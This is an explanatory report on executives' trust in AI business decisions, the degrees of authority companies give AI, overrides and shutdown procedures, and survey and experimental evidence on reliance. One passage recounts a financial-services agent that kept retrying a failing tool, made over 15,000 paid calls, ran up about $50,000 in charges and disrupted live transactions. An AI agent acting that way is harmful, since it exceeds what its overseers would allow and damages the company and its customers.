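# Executives' trust in AI decisions and companies' ability to override them

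## What does it mean to trust an AI decision, and what counts as an override?

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise on, and increasingly to make, decisions that managers and clerks used to make, such as which invoice to pay, whom to interview and how much stock to order. Companies differ in how far the people in charge trust those decisions, and in whether anyone could overrule or stop the system once it started to go wrong. Much of the public discussion confuses trust in a system with the ability to override it.

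Paying a supplier is a useful example for defining these terms, because companies already hand much of that work to software. Suppose a packaging firm sends a company an invoice for $40,000. A person or a system has to compare it with the order, check that the goods arrived, and release the money. According to the analyst firm Forrester, in *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, AI agents (systems that carry out several steps and act in other software as well as give advice) now read invoices, look for duplicates, match invoices to orders and propose fixes for mismatches, so that only ambiguous cases reach a person. Forrester adds that maturity varies widely between parts of the process. Now suppose the packaging firm has changed its bank details since its last invoice, and the AI system recommends payment anyway, with the company's finance director responsible for the result.

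### Trust, reliance and delegation

Trust is a finance director's belief that an AI system will decide well enough for her to rely on it. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Reliance is what she does with the system's output, such as whether she pays an invoice. Delegation is a grant of authority, such as letting the system pay invoices without anyone approving each one.

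The distinction between the first two comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. In their account, beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if nothing gets in the way. They therefore treat trust as based on beliefs rather than as a belief itself, although the two are hard to distinguish with a survey question.

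How much executives trust an AI system does not always match how much they rely on it. A finance director may tell an interviewer that the system is more accurate than her staff, and still have them recheck every invoice because the auditors insist. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. On the last working day of the month, with 600 invoices in the queue, a director who thinks poorly of the system may still approve them all in twenty minutes. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

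Delegation can vary independently of both trust and reliance. A director might follow every recommendation for a year and still refuse to let the system make payments on its own, which is full reliance with no delegation. Or she might inherit a system from a predecessor that already makes payments on its own, and distrust it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between an organisation's choice to buy an AI tool, an employee's voluntary choice to consult it, and how often that employee then replaces an initial judgement with the tool's. A company can therefore count as an adopter of AI even if its managers ignore the tool.

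A system's capability also does not determine how much a company delegates to it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple task. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) distinguishes the range of actions a company opens to an agent from the freedom it gives the agent to decide how to use them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) includes a case in which both are defined unusually clearly. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that lists the employee records it may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank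 transfer. The company says its hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

### Four degrees of AI authority

Engineers have long ranked systems by how they divide work between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues use five levels named after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer). Four levels are enough for company decisions.

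| Degree of authority | What happens to the $40,000 invoice | What happens if the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI advises | The system flags the new bank details; a clerk weighs this up and makes the payment, or doesn't | No money moves |
| The AI proposes and a person approves | The system prepares the payment; the finance director approves or rejects it | No money moves |
| The AI acts while a person monitors | The system schedules the payment; a supervisor watches and can step in | The money goes out |
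| The AI acts alone | The system pays; an auditor may look at a sample later | The money goes out |

The most important difference is in the last column. A distracted manager delays a payment in the first two degrees but lets it through in the other two. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), an older document from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, makes much the same distinctions. A human "in the loop" must act before a decision takes effect, a human "over the loop" supervises and can take control, and with the human "out of the loop" nobody can override the decision.

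Two things make surveys harder to interpret. First, a single system often works at several degrees at once. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, so "does your company let AI make payments?" may have no single answer. Second, the degree set out in a company's policy can differ from the degree in practice. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and the director with 600 invoices and twenty minutes illustrates the problem. Her company's policy document would put the system at the second degree, but the way she approves invoices puts it close to the fourth.

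### What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes of a decision depend on how much the company or anyone else loses if the decision is wrong, how far someone can undo it, and whom it affects. The PDPC's framework helps a company choose how much human involvement it needs by plotting the severity of harm against its probability. The framework also lists reversibility and the chance of obtaining redress as considerations.

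In the invoice case, the harm from a mistake depends on whether the company can recover the money and on who the supplier is. If the company pays the packaging firm $40,000 twice, the firm will probably credit the second payment next month. If the new bank details belong to a fraudster, the company may never get the $40,000 back. IMDA lists payments as irreversible actions, along with permanently deleting data. If the company wrongly withholds the money, a large supplier will send a reminder, but a family firm may miss its own payroll.

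Dayos, a business-software company whose case IMDA also reports, applied this kind of reasoning to its internal IT requests by scoring each type on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. An agent handled about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. Another 30% needed an engineer's approval, and the agent did not touch the remaining 10%, which included security changes. Whether a human can realistically review a step is a separate question from how much is at stake. The PDPC gives the example of high-speed financial trading, where having a human in the loop would not be feasible however much money is at risk.

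"High-stakes" is also different from "strategic". A strategic decision sets a company's direction, such as which market to enter or which product line to close. Many strategic decisions are large and hard to undo, but some aren't; a three-month trial in one shop can be strategic and cost little. Routine decisions can do great damage because there are so many of them. PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026), an opinion piece in a payments trade publication, gives the example of a 1% error rate causing 100 problems a day, which implies about 10,000 decisions a day. If each error cost $500 on average (an invented figure), the company would lose $50,000 a day, or $12.5 million over 250 working days, even though no single decision would be large enough for a board to discuss.

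Real payment data also suggest that routine mistakes can add up to large sums. Trustmi reported that it had stopped $5 billion in errors in a year's payments of $240 billion, or $1 in every $48 (Bacudo, 2026, *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*). Duplicates made up about half. However, Trustmi is describing the success of its own service, and the figures don't link the errors to AI.

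AI also changes the problem because one fault can repeat at machine speed. IMDA warns that agents may act too fast for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. A financial-services provider was using an agent to clean up anomalies in its ledger. The agent met a corrupted empty value, its record-formatting tool failed, and it kept trying. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. This is a vendor's second-hand account, so the details deserve some caution.

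Payment systems have traditionally limited such damage by splitting the work, so that the employee who orders goods cannot also approve the invoice and release the money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) points out that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments can bring those separate controls under one identity.

### Overriding one decision and suspending a system

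An override is a human act that rejects, changes or reverses an AI decision, or that suspends the system making such decisions. The finance director can override a single decision by refusing the $40,000 payment, correcting the amount, or trying to recover the money through the bank afterwards. The same software will still process the next invoice. She can also stop the system from paying anyone.

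Whether she needs to reject one payment or suspend the system depends on the fault. If the system has misread one blurred scan, rejecting that payment is enough. If it generally fails to notice changed bank details, rejecting one payment saves $40,000, but the system could make the same mistake with any other supplier. Suspending it, however, means somebody has to process the invoices by hand, because the suppliers still need to be paid.

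The EU's AI Act keeps the two acts apart. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight of high-risk systems, requires that the people in charge can "disregard, override or reverse" an output. A separate point requires that they can interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For payments, a safe state would at least mean that nobody is left guessing which transfers went out. (A tool for paying suppliers would not normally count as high-risk under the Act. Systems for hiring do.)

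A company may well be able to shut down an AI system but not correct its individual decisions, or the reverse. At the highest level in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user can only read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch, so they can't correct one step without stopping them all. In another company, every clerk might be able to reject an invoice while nobody knows who may switch the system off. A shutdown procedure, often called a kill switch, is the prepared set of steps for halting a whole system. Override capacity requires more than this procedure, because the company must have demonstrated that it can detect when a system is failing, stop it in time and carry on without it.

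An override rate is hard for an outsider to interpret without knowing how often the system errs. IMDA suggests that companies track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and says that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It may equally be a sign that the system is good. Overriding one invoice decision in a thousand is reassuring if the system errs about that often, but alarming if it errs on one in fifty.

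### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. With AI advice, the corresponding behaviours are overreliance and algorithm aversion. Overreliance means following AI output where one's own judgement or a check would have given a better result. Algorithm aversion means choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's although the algorithm is known to perform better.

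Trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be wrong for a particular kind of decision. Suppose the payment system is right on 99% of ordinary invoices and 80% of those with new bank details, and that one invoice in twenty has new bank details. Its overall accuracy is then 98%. A finance director who trusts it at 98% is well calibrated overall but trusts it far too much on invoices with new bank details, such as the packaging firm's. She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that tracks what the system can do in each of its tasks.

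Even when trust is well calibrated, whether to rely on the system also depends on the alternative and the stakes. If her clerks judge only 70% of the changed-details cases correctly, the system is still more accurate at 80%. But a one-in-five chance of error on $40,000 that may never be recovered justifies a phone call to the supplier. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter standard, appropriate reliance, under which a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Someone who approves everything from a 98% accurate system will be right 98% of the time but won't meet this standard, because they haven't distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

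All of this assumes that someone can eventually find out whether the system was right. They usually can with invoices, because the real supplier complains, but often can't with a recommendation to enter the Brazilian market, because the company never sees what would have happened otherwise. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a substitute for recommendations from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They put the same choice to the model repeatedly, then reorder the options, make the circumstances more specific, and shift to related circumstances. A recommendation that survives more of these changes gets a higher grade. Higher grades went with more agreement among independent people for all seven models tested, and the relationship was statistically significant for six. But people can agree on a wrong answer, and a model can consistently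 give one, so for many strategic decisions an executive still has no good way to check whether her trust is calibrated.

### Three kinds of evidence

Surveys measure how much executives say they trust AI. They are the only method that can reach large numbers of executives and ask about many types of decision. But they cannot show what respondents do when they are busy, and an answer about "trusting AI with payments" doesn't show which of the four degrees the respondent had in mind. Many of these surveys also come from companies that sell AI products or advice, which could influence the results.

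Experiments measure reliance. In the usual design, a participant gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The researcher knows the correct answer, so can count how often participants accept wrong advice or refuse right advice, and random assignment can show what caused differences in these counts. The weak point is that most experiments use novices, as did 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Yu and colleagues add that such studies measure how far people defer to a tool they have been given, whereas at work many people would never open it.

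Company records (logs, audits, incident reports) cover real money and the people responsible for it. A log can show that an approver spent two seconds on a payment, which that approver might not mention in a survey. But companies choose what to publish, including the cases in IMDA's framework. Records also rarely show what would have happened if the decision had been different. If the finance director blocks the $40,000 payment, the log will show an override, but someone would have to call the packaging firm about its bank account to find out whether the override was a good one.

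## How much do executives say they trust AI in each type of decision?

Few executives say they would let an AI agent run an important business process alone, but many say they trust AI's advice, in some surveys more than they trust a colleague's. Headlines tend to describe either result as "trust in AI". The surveys differ in their questions, respondents and funders, and few measure trust separately for each task.

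### Trust in agents, task by task

*From the Edge to the Core* (2025), a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services report, includes a July 2025 survey of 603 *Harvard Business Review* readers. Asked about their organization's current level of trust in AI agents, only 6% said it fully trusts them to handle core processes from end to end, such as the whole purchasing process. Another 43% said theirs trusts agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% said theirs trusts them with supervised uses or complex processes outside the core of the business. The rest reported no trust (8%) or didn't know (4%). The automation company Workato sponsored the report, and *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025) names Amazon Web Services as a second sponsor.

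The 6% shows real caution, but the answers mix the type of task with the amount of supervision. A company that trusts agents with routine tasks, and also with complex ones under supervision, fits two answers but could give only one. So the small difference between 43% and 39% doesn't show that executives prefer routine tasks. The combined total is safer to use. 88% reported trusting agents with something, and nearly all of those stopped short of core processes.

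Many of these respondents also had little experience with agents. Only 9% worked at organisations that had fully deployed them, while half were at organisations piloting or exploring them and 31% were at organisations still considering them. Not all of the respondents were executives. Two-thirds were senior managers, executives or board members, 18% were middle managers and 16% held other grades.

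For its *AI Agent Survey* (2025), the accounting and consulting firm PwC asked 308 US executives, all directors or above, which tasks they trusted AI agents to handle. The survey ran from 22 to 28 April 2025. Data analysis ranked highest at 38%, followed by performance improvement (35%) and daily collaboration with human colleagues (31%). Autonomous interactions with employees (22%) and financial transactions (20%) ranked lowest.

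A random sample of 308 would have a margin of error of about five points on each figure. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the 18-point gap between data analysis and financial transactions, but it could easily explain the two-point gap between financial transactions and employee interactions. PwC fairly describes a sharp drop in trust for high-stakes activities, but trust was not high even for data analysis. More than six in ten respondents did not name it, while 79% said their companies were adopting agents. PwC doesn't say how many tasks each person could pick, and a limit would have lowered all the percentages.

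PwC's Irish firm ran a similar survey and got lower figures. Power (2025), in *Scaling AI agents*, reports that 9% of Irish respondents had high trust in agents for data analysis, 4% for autonomous customer interactions and none for financial transactions. The three uses rank in the same order as in the American survey, but the percentages aren't comparable because "high trust" is a stricter test than "trust". Power also gives no sample size. If there were 50 respondents, a result of zero would be compatible with a true share of about 6%.

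### Surveys from 2026

The software company SAS commissioned a survey of 2,700 "decision-makers" in 28 countries. According to SAS (2026), the analyst firm IDC collected the data. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents trust agentic AI and three-quarters trust generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *Trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI* (Gibson, 2026) gives the figure for generative AI as 76%. Nearly 90% of respondents said that agents played some role in decisions at their organisations, so more than a fifth of respondents must work somewhere that uses agents in decisions but not trust agents themselves. The question about trust didn't specify a type of decision, so someone who answered yes may have been thinking of meeting notes or of loan approvals.

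The technology publication VentureBeat asked about releasing code or system changes into live software based on automated tests, with no human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents either allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The word "trusting" overstates the August result, because the 56% includes 24% who were still only planning to allow such changes. The other 32% already allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

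Large companies in the goods trade were much stricter. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a May survey of 60 senior technology executives at US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. No firm fully allowed autonomous action, and only 5% of retailers let agents execute actions with human approval. If the 60 executives were spread evenly over the three industries, that 5% is one retailer. The wholesalers still used AI in 35 of the survey's 75 tasks, including drafting contracts and detecting security threats.

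S&P Global's 451 Research has asked companies about their trust in AI predictions since 2023. In its 2026 survey, only 17% of enterprises fully trusted predictions from their own AI, and 16% fully trusted those from other organisations' AI (Roy, 2026, *Not quite automatic*). Yet 36% automated financial transactions from end to end with little or no routine human involvement, more than for any other type of decision. Financial planning and analysis followed at 33%, and asset valuation at 31%. Roy also reports that only 22% of organisations had any fully automated "decision optimization" deployment. The 36% and 22% figures can't both describe all organisations under one definition of automation, so the 36% probably covers a narrower group or uses a looser definition.

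Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems, worked with the Harris Poll to survey 900 chief executives. 94% would be comfortable telling their board that AI had influenced a strategic recommendation. For business-critical decisions, 51% keep humans in the loop, and 34% have AI recommend and humans approve. It is hard to tell how these two answers differ, because a person who must approve a recommendation is usually considered in the loop. Only 4% never ask for a justification of AI recommendations.

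### Trust in AI as an adviser

Trust looks much higher in surveys about advice. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI in their jobs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives trusted AI more than their own judgement, as did 34.8% of the 1,547 managers and 16.3% of the 2,952 individual contributors, who manage nobody. Given the number of executives surveyed, the two-point difference between executives and managers could be due to chance, but the gap between those two groups and individual contributors is far too large for that.

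Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, offers several explanations. Leaders mostly need summaries and high-level answers, which AI does well, while their staff deal with specifics, where its weaknesses show. Leaders are also under pressure to answer many questions quickly, and he thinks AI suits executives who are "seldom wrong, never in doubt". The first explanation implies that executives may be judging AI correctly for the work they give it, while the second implies that they are overconfident. Charter's trust question can't distinguish between these possibilities.

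Charter's other results suggest that executives don't always believe what AI tells them. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that 81% of executives said they always or usually check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. But executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. A question about trust alone would not show that executives sometimes rely on AI output they don't trust.

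Surveys by two software companies found even more trust in AI advice. SAP's 2025 research, which Batchelder also cites, found that 74% of executives trusted AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports on a survey of UK business leaders by Confluent, which sells data-streaming software. Of these leaders, 79% trusted AI to help them with complex decisions, 62% used it to make most of their decisions, and 46% relied on it more than on colleagues' advice. When AI disagreed with them, 70% second-guessed their own judgement. Deloitte's 2026 *Global Human Capital Trends* survey also found that 60% of executives regularly used AI in decisions.

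The table lists the main surveys. It gives the question's original wording for Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, and the other rows paraphrase the sponsor's or journalist's description.

| Survey and sponsor | Sample | Date | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services; Workato and Amazon Web Services paid | 603 readers involved in technology decisions | July 2025 | Which answer "best describes your organization's current level of trust in agentic AI" | Core processes 6%; routine tasks only 43%; supervised or noncore 39%; none 8% |
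| PwC, US | 308 executives | April 2025 | Which tasks they trust agents to handle | Data analysis 38%; employee interactions 22%; financial transactions 20% |
| PwC Ireland, reported by Power | Irish respondents, number not given | 2025 | Whether they have high trust in agents for each task | Data analysis 9%; customer interactions 4%; financial transactions 0% |
| SAS, reported by Semafor | 2,700 decision-makers, 28 countries | Published September 2026 | Whether they trust each form of AI | Agentic 66%; generative about 75% |
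| VentureBeat, reported by Plumb | 140 readers and panel members | August 2026 | Whether the company allows, or is building towards, unreviewed production changes | 56% of those at companies with agents |
| PYMNTS | 60 technology executives, large US firms | May 2026 | What access the firm gives agents | Look-up only: wholesale 100%, retail 90%, construction 85% |
| S&P Global's 451 Research, reported by Roy | Enterprises, number not given | 2026 edition | Whether they fully trust their own AI's predictions | 17% |
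| Dataiku, with the Harris Poll | 900 chief executives | 2026 | Whether they would tell the board AI influenced a strategic recommendation; how they make critical decisions | Comfortable 94%; humans in the loop 51%; AI recommends and humans approve 34% |
| SAP, reported by Batchelder | Executives, number not given | 2025 | Whether they trust AI over colleagues or friends for business advice | 74% |
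| Confluent, reported by ITPro | UK leaders, number not given | Not given | Whether they trust AI to help with complex decisions; whether they rely on it more than on colleagues | 79%; 46% |
| Charter, reported by Peck | 5,002 US office workers who use AI | August 2026 | Whether they trust AI more than their own judgement | Executives 32.8%; managers 34.8%; individual contributors 16.3% |

### Why the surveys seem to conflict

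Most of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between taking AI's advice and letting it act. The same 900 people answered both kinds of question in Dataiku's survey, so differences between samples can't explain the split in their answers. Nearly all credited AI with influencing a strategic recommendation, and a large majority described some human involvement in critical decisions. The wholesalers in the PYMNTS survey also used AI widely but did not allow it to execute decisions.

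The surveys also differ in whether they asked about the executive or the company. Charter, SAP and Confluent asked executives about their own habits, while Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, VentureBeat and PYMNTS asked what their organisations trusted or allowed. A finance director might ask a chatbot whether to change packaging suppliers and take its answer over her deputy's, yet work for a company that doesn't let AI agents release payments. She could truthfully report high trust in AI in Charter's survey and low trust in PYMNTS's. Auditors, insurers and regulators also influence company policy, so a strict policy may reflect their views more than hers.

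The wording of the question matters more than the headlines suggest. In Charter's survey, 33% of executives said they trust AI more than their own judgement. In Confluent's, 46% of leaders said they trust it more than colleagues' advice, and in SAP's, 74% of executives said they trust it more than colleagues or friends. An executive who trusts her own judgement but not her colleagues' could agree with the last two statements and reject the first. Asking which source people turn to first measures something else, since someone can start with her own judgement and still give way when AI contradicts it. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 US workers by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. It found that 97% turned to their own judgement, or to coworkers and managers, before AI.

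Survey answers about "trust" in AI can be hard to interpret. In SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025), 78% of 2,375 respondents reported "complete trust" in AI. But SAS's press release, *Study: Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards*, puts complete trust at 48% for generative AI, 33% for agentic AI and 18% for traditional AI, such as the machine learning that banks have used for years. The 78% may count anyone who completely trusted at least one form, though SAS doesn't explain it. Complete trust was also higher for quantum AI (26%) than for traditional AI, although SAS describes quantum AI as experimental and mostly confined to research labs. Some of these respondents were probably reporting enthusiasm rather than trust.

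The results also depend on who was surveyed. Charter excluded people who don't use AI at work, which must raise its trust figures, and the excluded group may be large. Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don't* (2026) reports that 33% of employees in a global survey by the software company WalkMe had not used AI at all. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services left out organisations that had never considered agents. VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and people who follow AI news that closely probably work at companies that are unusually keen on AI. This may partly explain why over a quarter of VentureBeat's respondents already allowed some unreviewed changes, while none of the 60 goods firms fully allowed autonomous action.

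The sponsors of these surveys also have an interest in finding a problem that their products can solve, whether it is too little trust in AI or too much. Workato's chief information officer uses the 6% figure, in his foreword to the report, to argue for "enterprise orchestration", which Workato sells. After reporting low trust, PwC recommends adopting responsible AI and mentions its own system for managing agents. Dataiku concludes that chief executives need better AI governance. Confluent reports that 91% of its leaders would be more confident in AI with real-time data, and that 67% plan to invest in data streaming. There is no sign that any of these sponsors invented answers, but they choose the questions and the headline, and it is hard to say no to a question like Confluent's about real-time data.

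PYMNTS and 451 Research, which publish research, found as much caution about autonomous action as the companies selling controls did, so the low figures don't depend on the vendors. The very high figures on advice have less independent support. The best comparison available is Charter's 33%, less than half of SAP's 74%, although the two questions differ.

### Does trust depend on the type of decision?

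Executives fairly consistently say they trust AI less when it has more authority. PwC's American and Irish respondents trusted agents more with analysis than with transactions, and SAS's respondents trusted generative AI more than agents in both 2025 and 2026. In the Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey, few respondents trusted agents to run a core process autonomously, but most accepted them for narrower or supervised work. The main exception is SAS's 2025 survey, in which trust in traditional AI was low even though much of that technology only makes predictions for people to use.

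Trust follows the subject of the decision much less closely. Financial transactions are the clearest case, coming last in PwC's list of trusted tasks but first in 451 Research's list of automated ones. This is most likely because the category is too broad, covering both an expense claim for a $30 taxi and a $40,000 payment to a supplier with new bank details. Roy argues that companies can safely automate simple, repetitive decisions that they can reverse, for instance through a refund, and gives small expense claims as an example. Singapore's IMDA, by contrast, lists payments among irreversible actions. An executive could reasonably distrust agents with "financial transactions" in general even if their company has automated thousands of small ones.

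It is also hard to say how much executives trust AI with decisions about people. In PwC's survey, only 22% of executives trusted agents with autonomous employee interactions, many of which must be trivial. But 27% of the UK leaders in Confluent's survey used AI for hiring and firing, where a mistake can leave someone without a job. Both results can be true, because the leaders were presumably taking AI's advice while the agents would have acted on their own, though they show that executives as a group don't keep AI out of personnel matters.

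In Dataiku's survey of chief executives, 83% believed an AI agent could give counsel as good as or better than a board member's, and 76% thought AI could write a better strategic plan than an executive could. Roy considers strategic decisions poorly suited to any automation because they are complex, risky and hard to explain. The chief executives might well agree with him about automation, since they were rating the quality of a plan that a board would still have to approve.

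Banking may become another exception to the idea that companies keep high-stakes decisions for people. SAS's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes banks moving towards AI that makes key credit, treasury and risk decisions on its own. This is an expectation, and SAS sells AI to banks, so it is weak evidence of how much bankers trust AI today. But it suggests that they see the present limits as temporary.

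The surveys can't separate the effect of stakes on trust from the effect of the AI's authority, because the two nearly always change together. In PwC's list, data analysis is both the least dangerous task and the one closest to advice, while financial transactions are riskier and require the agent to act. Researchers could better separate the two by asking executives about one decision, such as paying a packaging firm, at each degree of authority, for payments of both $400 and $400,000. In experiments, they can vary the stakes directly while keeping the task the same.

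### Has trust fallen?

Several survey sponsors report a decline in trust, and 451 Research has the best evidence for one because it repeated the same measure in the same survey programme. In 2023, 25% of enterprises fully trusted predictions from their own AI and 24% fully trusted those from other organisations' AI. By 2026, the figures were 17% and 16%. Part of the decline could come from more cautious companies joining the sample, since a business with its own AI in 2023 was more likely to be an enthusiast than one in 2026. The AI is different too, as a company's own applications in 2026 are more likely to include language models. The decline may therefore be real even if nobody changed their mind about the same system.

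VentureBeat's drop from 75% to 56% in a single month is harder to believe as a change in company policy. The 19-point fall is probably more than chance, since about 118 of the August respondents worked at companies with agents, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly nine points. Plumb also checked whether a different mix of respondents explained the fall. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August, but the figure also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. This group was more permissive than average in both months, so its larger share in August should have raised the overall figure.

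However, that check covers only one characteristic, and VentureBeat recruited a separate, self-selected group each month. An earlier VentureBeat article, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), adds to the doubt. Published on 23 July, it reported that two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. If those 157 included companies without agents, the comparable August figure is 47%, a fall about as large as the one Plumb reports. If they came from a separate, earlier survey of companies with agents, the series would run from 67% to 75% to 56% within months, which would suggest that the samples were unstable.

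Dataiku reports that the share of executives who believed AI could match a board member's counsel fell from 94% in 2025 to 83% in 2026. The share who believed it could outdo an executive's strategic plan fell from 89% to 76%. Both drops are too large to be due to chance in a random sample of 900, provided the 2025 poll was of similar size and covered similar companies and countries. Dataiku's article doesn't describe the 2025 sample, so the comparison is uncertain.

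SAS's two editions can't show whether trust rose or fell. The 66% with trust in 2026 is double the 33% with complete trust in agents in 2025, but lower than the 78% with complete trust in AI that year. SAS's measure of how trustworthy companies' AI practices are also seems to have changed. South Africa scored 2.72 on a scale of 0 to 5 in the 2025 report, which is about 54 out of 100. But Gibson reports that the country rose by 23.9 points to 67.9 in 2026, which implies a starting score of 44.

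If trust has fallen while the technology has improved, bad experiences are one possible reason. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before release said that in the previous year an agent or language-model feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Plumb notes that the survey doesn't establish why companies became more cautious. Yet spending plans hardly changed, with 30% expecting human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 31% in July.

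## Does willingness to rely on AI fall as the stakes rise?

Willingness to rely on AI probably falls as the stakes rise, but not by much. In an experiment that varied only the stakes of a business decision, 83% of students followed the better of two advisers, a computer program, when little depended on the decision, compared with 69% when the company's survival depended on it. Managers in other studies were similarly cautious about decisions that affect people and about AI that acts without approval, but executives also sometimes follow AI advice too readily. Whether caution at high stakes is a mistake depends largely on how well people know the AI's accuracy and on who takes the blame when the AI is wrong.

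### Six services with different stakes

Economists at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany first studied the question by comparing services. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), they asked 143 students to imagine running a business and choose whether an algorithm or human experts should carry out its service. Each student considered one of six services: driving passengers, evaluating MRI scans, assessing criminal case files, matching people on a dating site, choosing recipes for meal boxes, or forecasting the weather.

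For all six, the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. To determine whether the service succeeded, each student drew a card from a pack of ten, which held seven winning cards for the algorithm or six for the experts. A winning card earned the student €4, so choosing the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and choosing the experts €2.40. The researchers counted every choice of the experts as algorithm aversion, because the student knowingly gave up an average of 40 cents.

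Students chose the algorithm less often when the decision was more serious. Only 51% chose it for driving, MRI scans and criminal files, compared with 71% for dating, recipes and weather (p = 0.014, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 14 times in 1,000). The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought students would think harder about serious decisions. Students also rated how serious their situation was from 0 to 10. For each extra point, they were about 4 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 7.

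Economists at two conferences and a reviewer for the journal objected that the six services differ in much more than their stakes. A student might reject the driverless car because she has read about crashes, and accept the computer's weather forecast because meteorologists have used computers for decades. To address this, the researchers divided the services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways, including by how familiar the task is and how mature the technology is. The division by stakes gave the biggest gap, but the division by maturity came fairly close (p = 0.056), and a division picked at random would have a one in ten chance of giving the biggest gap anyway.

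The students' own ratings of seriousness don't solve the problem, because the ratings also depended on the service. The students also seem to have considered even the "trivial" services fairly serious, giving recipe boxes an average of 7.9 out of 10 and criminal case files 8.7.

Earlier studies disagreed too. Filiz and colleagues cite Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, who found that distrust of algorithms varied with the context. They also cite Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, who varied how much harm an algorithm's error did (wrongly denying someone a job or a loan, for example) and found no effect. Neither study told participants that the algorithm was the more reliable option or paid them for choosing well.

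### One decision with different consequences

The Ostfalia group answered the objection with a second experiment, reported in *When it really matters* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024). This time, 150 students all faced the same decision. They imagined being managers at a large company that had to make a complicated decision but lacked the expertise, and so would follow outside advice. They could choose an experienced management consultant, who got such decisions right in 60 cases out of 100, or a specialised computer program, which got them right in 70.

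Half of the students read that the decision was not very important and would change turnover and profit only minimally either way. The other half read that success would improve turnover and profit significantly, while failure would damage them dramatically and threaten the company's existence. The instructions were otherwise identical.

| Students | Chose the consultant at low stakes | Chose the consultant at high stakes |
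| --- | --- | --- |
| All 150 | 13 of 75 (17%) | 23 of 75 (31%) |
| 99 business students | 6 of 52 (12%) | 17 of 47 (36%) |
| 51 other students | 7 of 23 (30%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |

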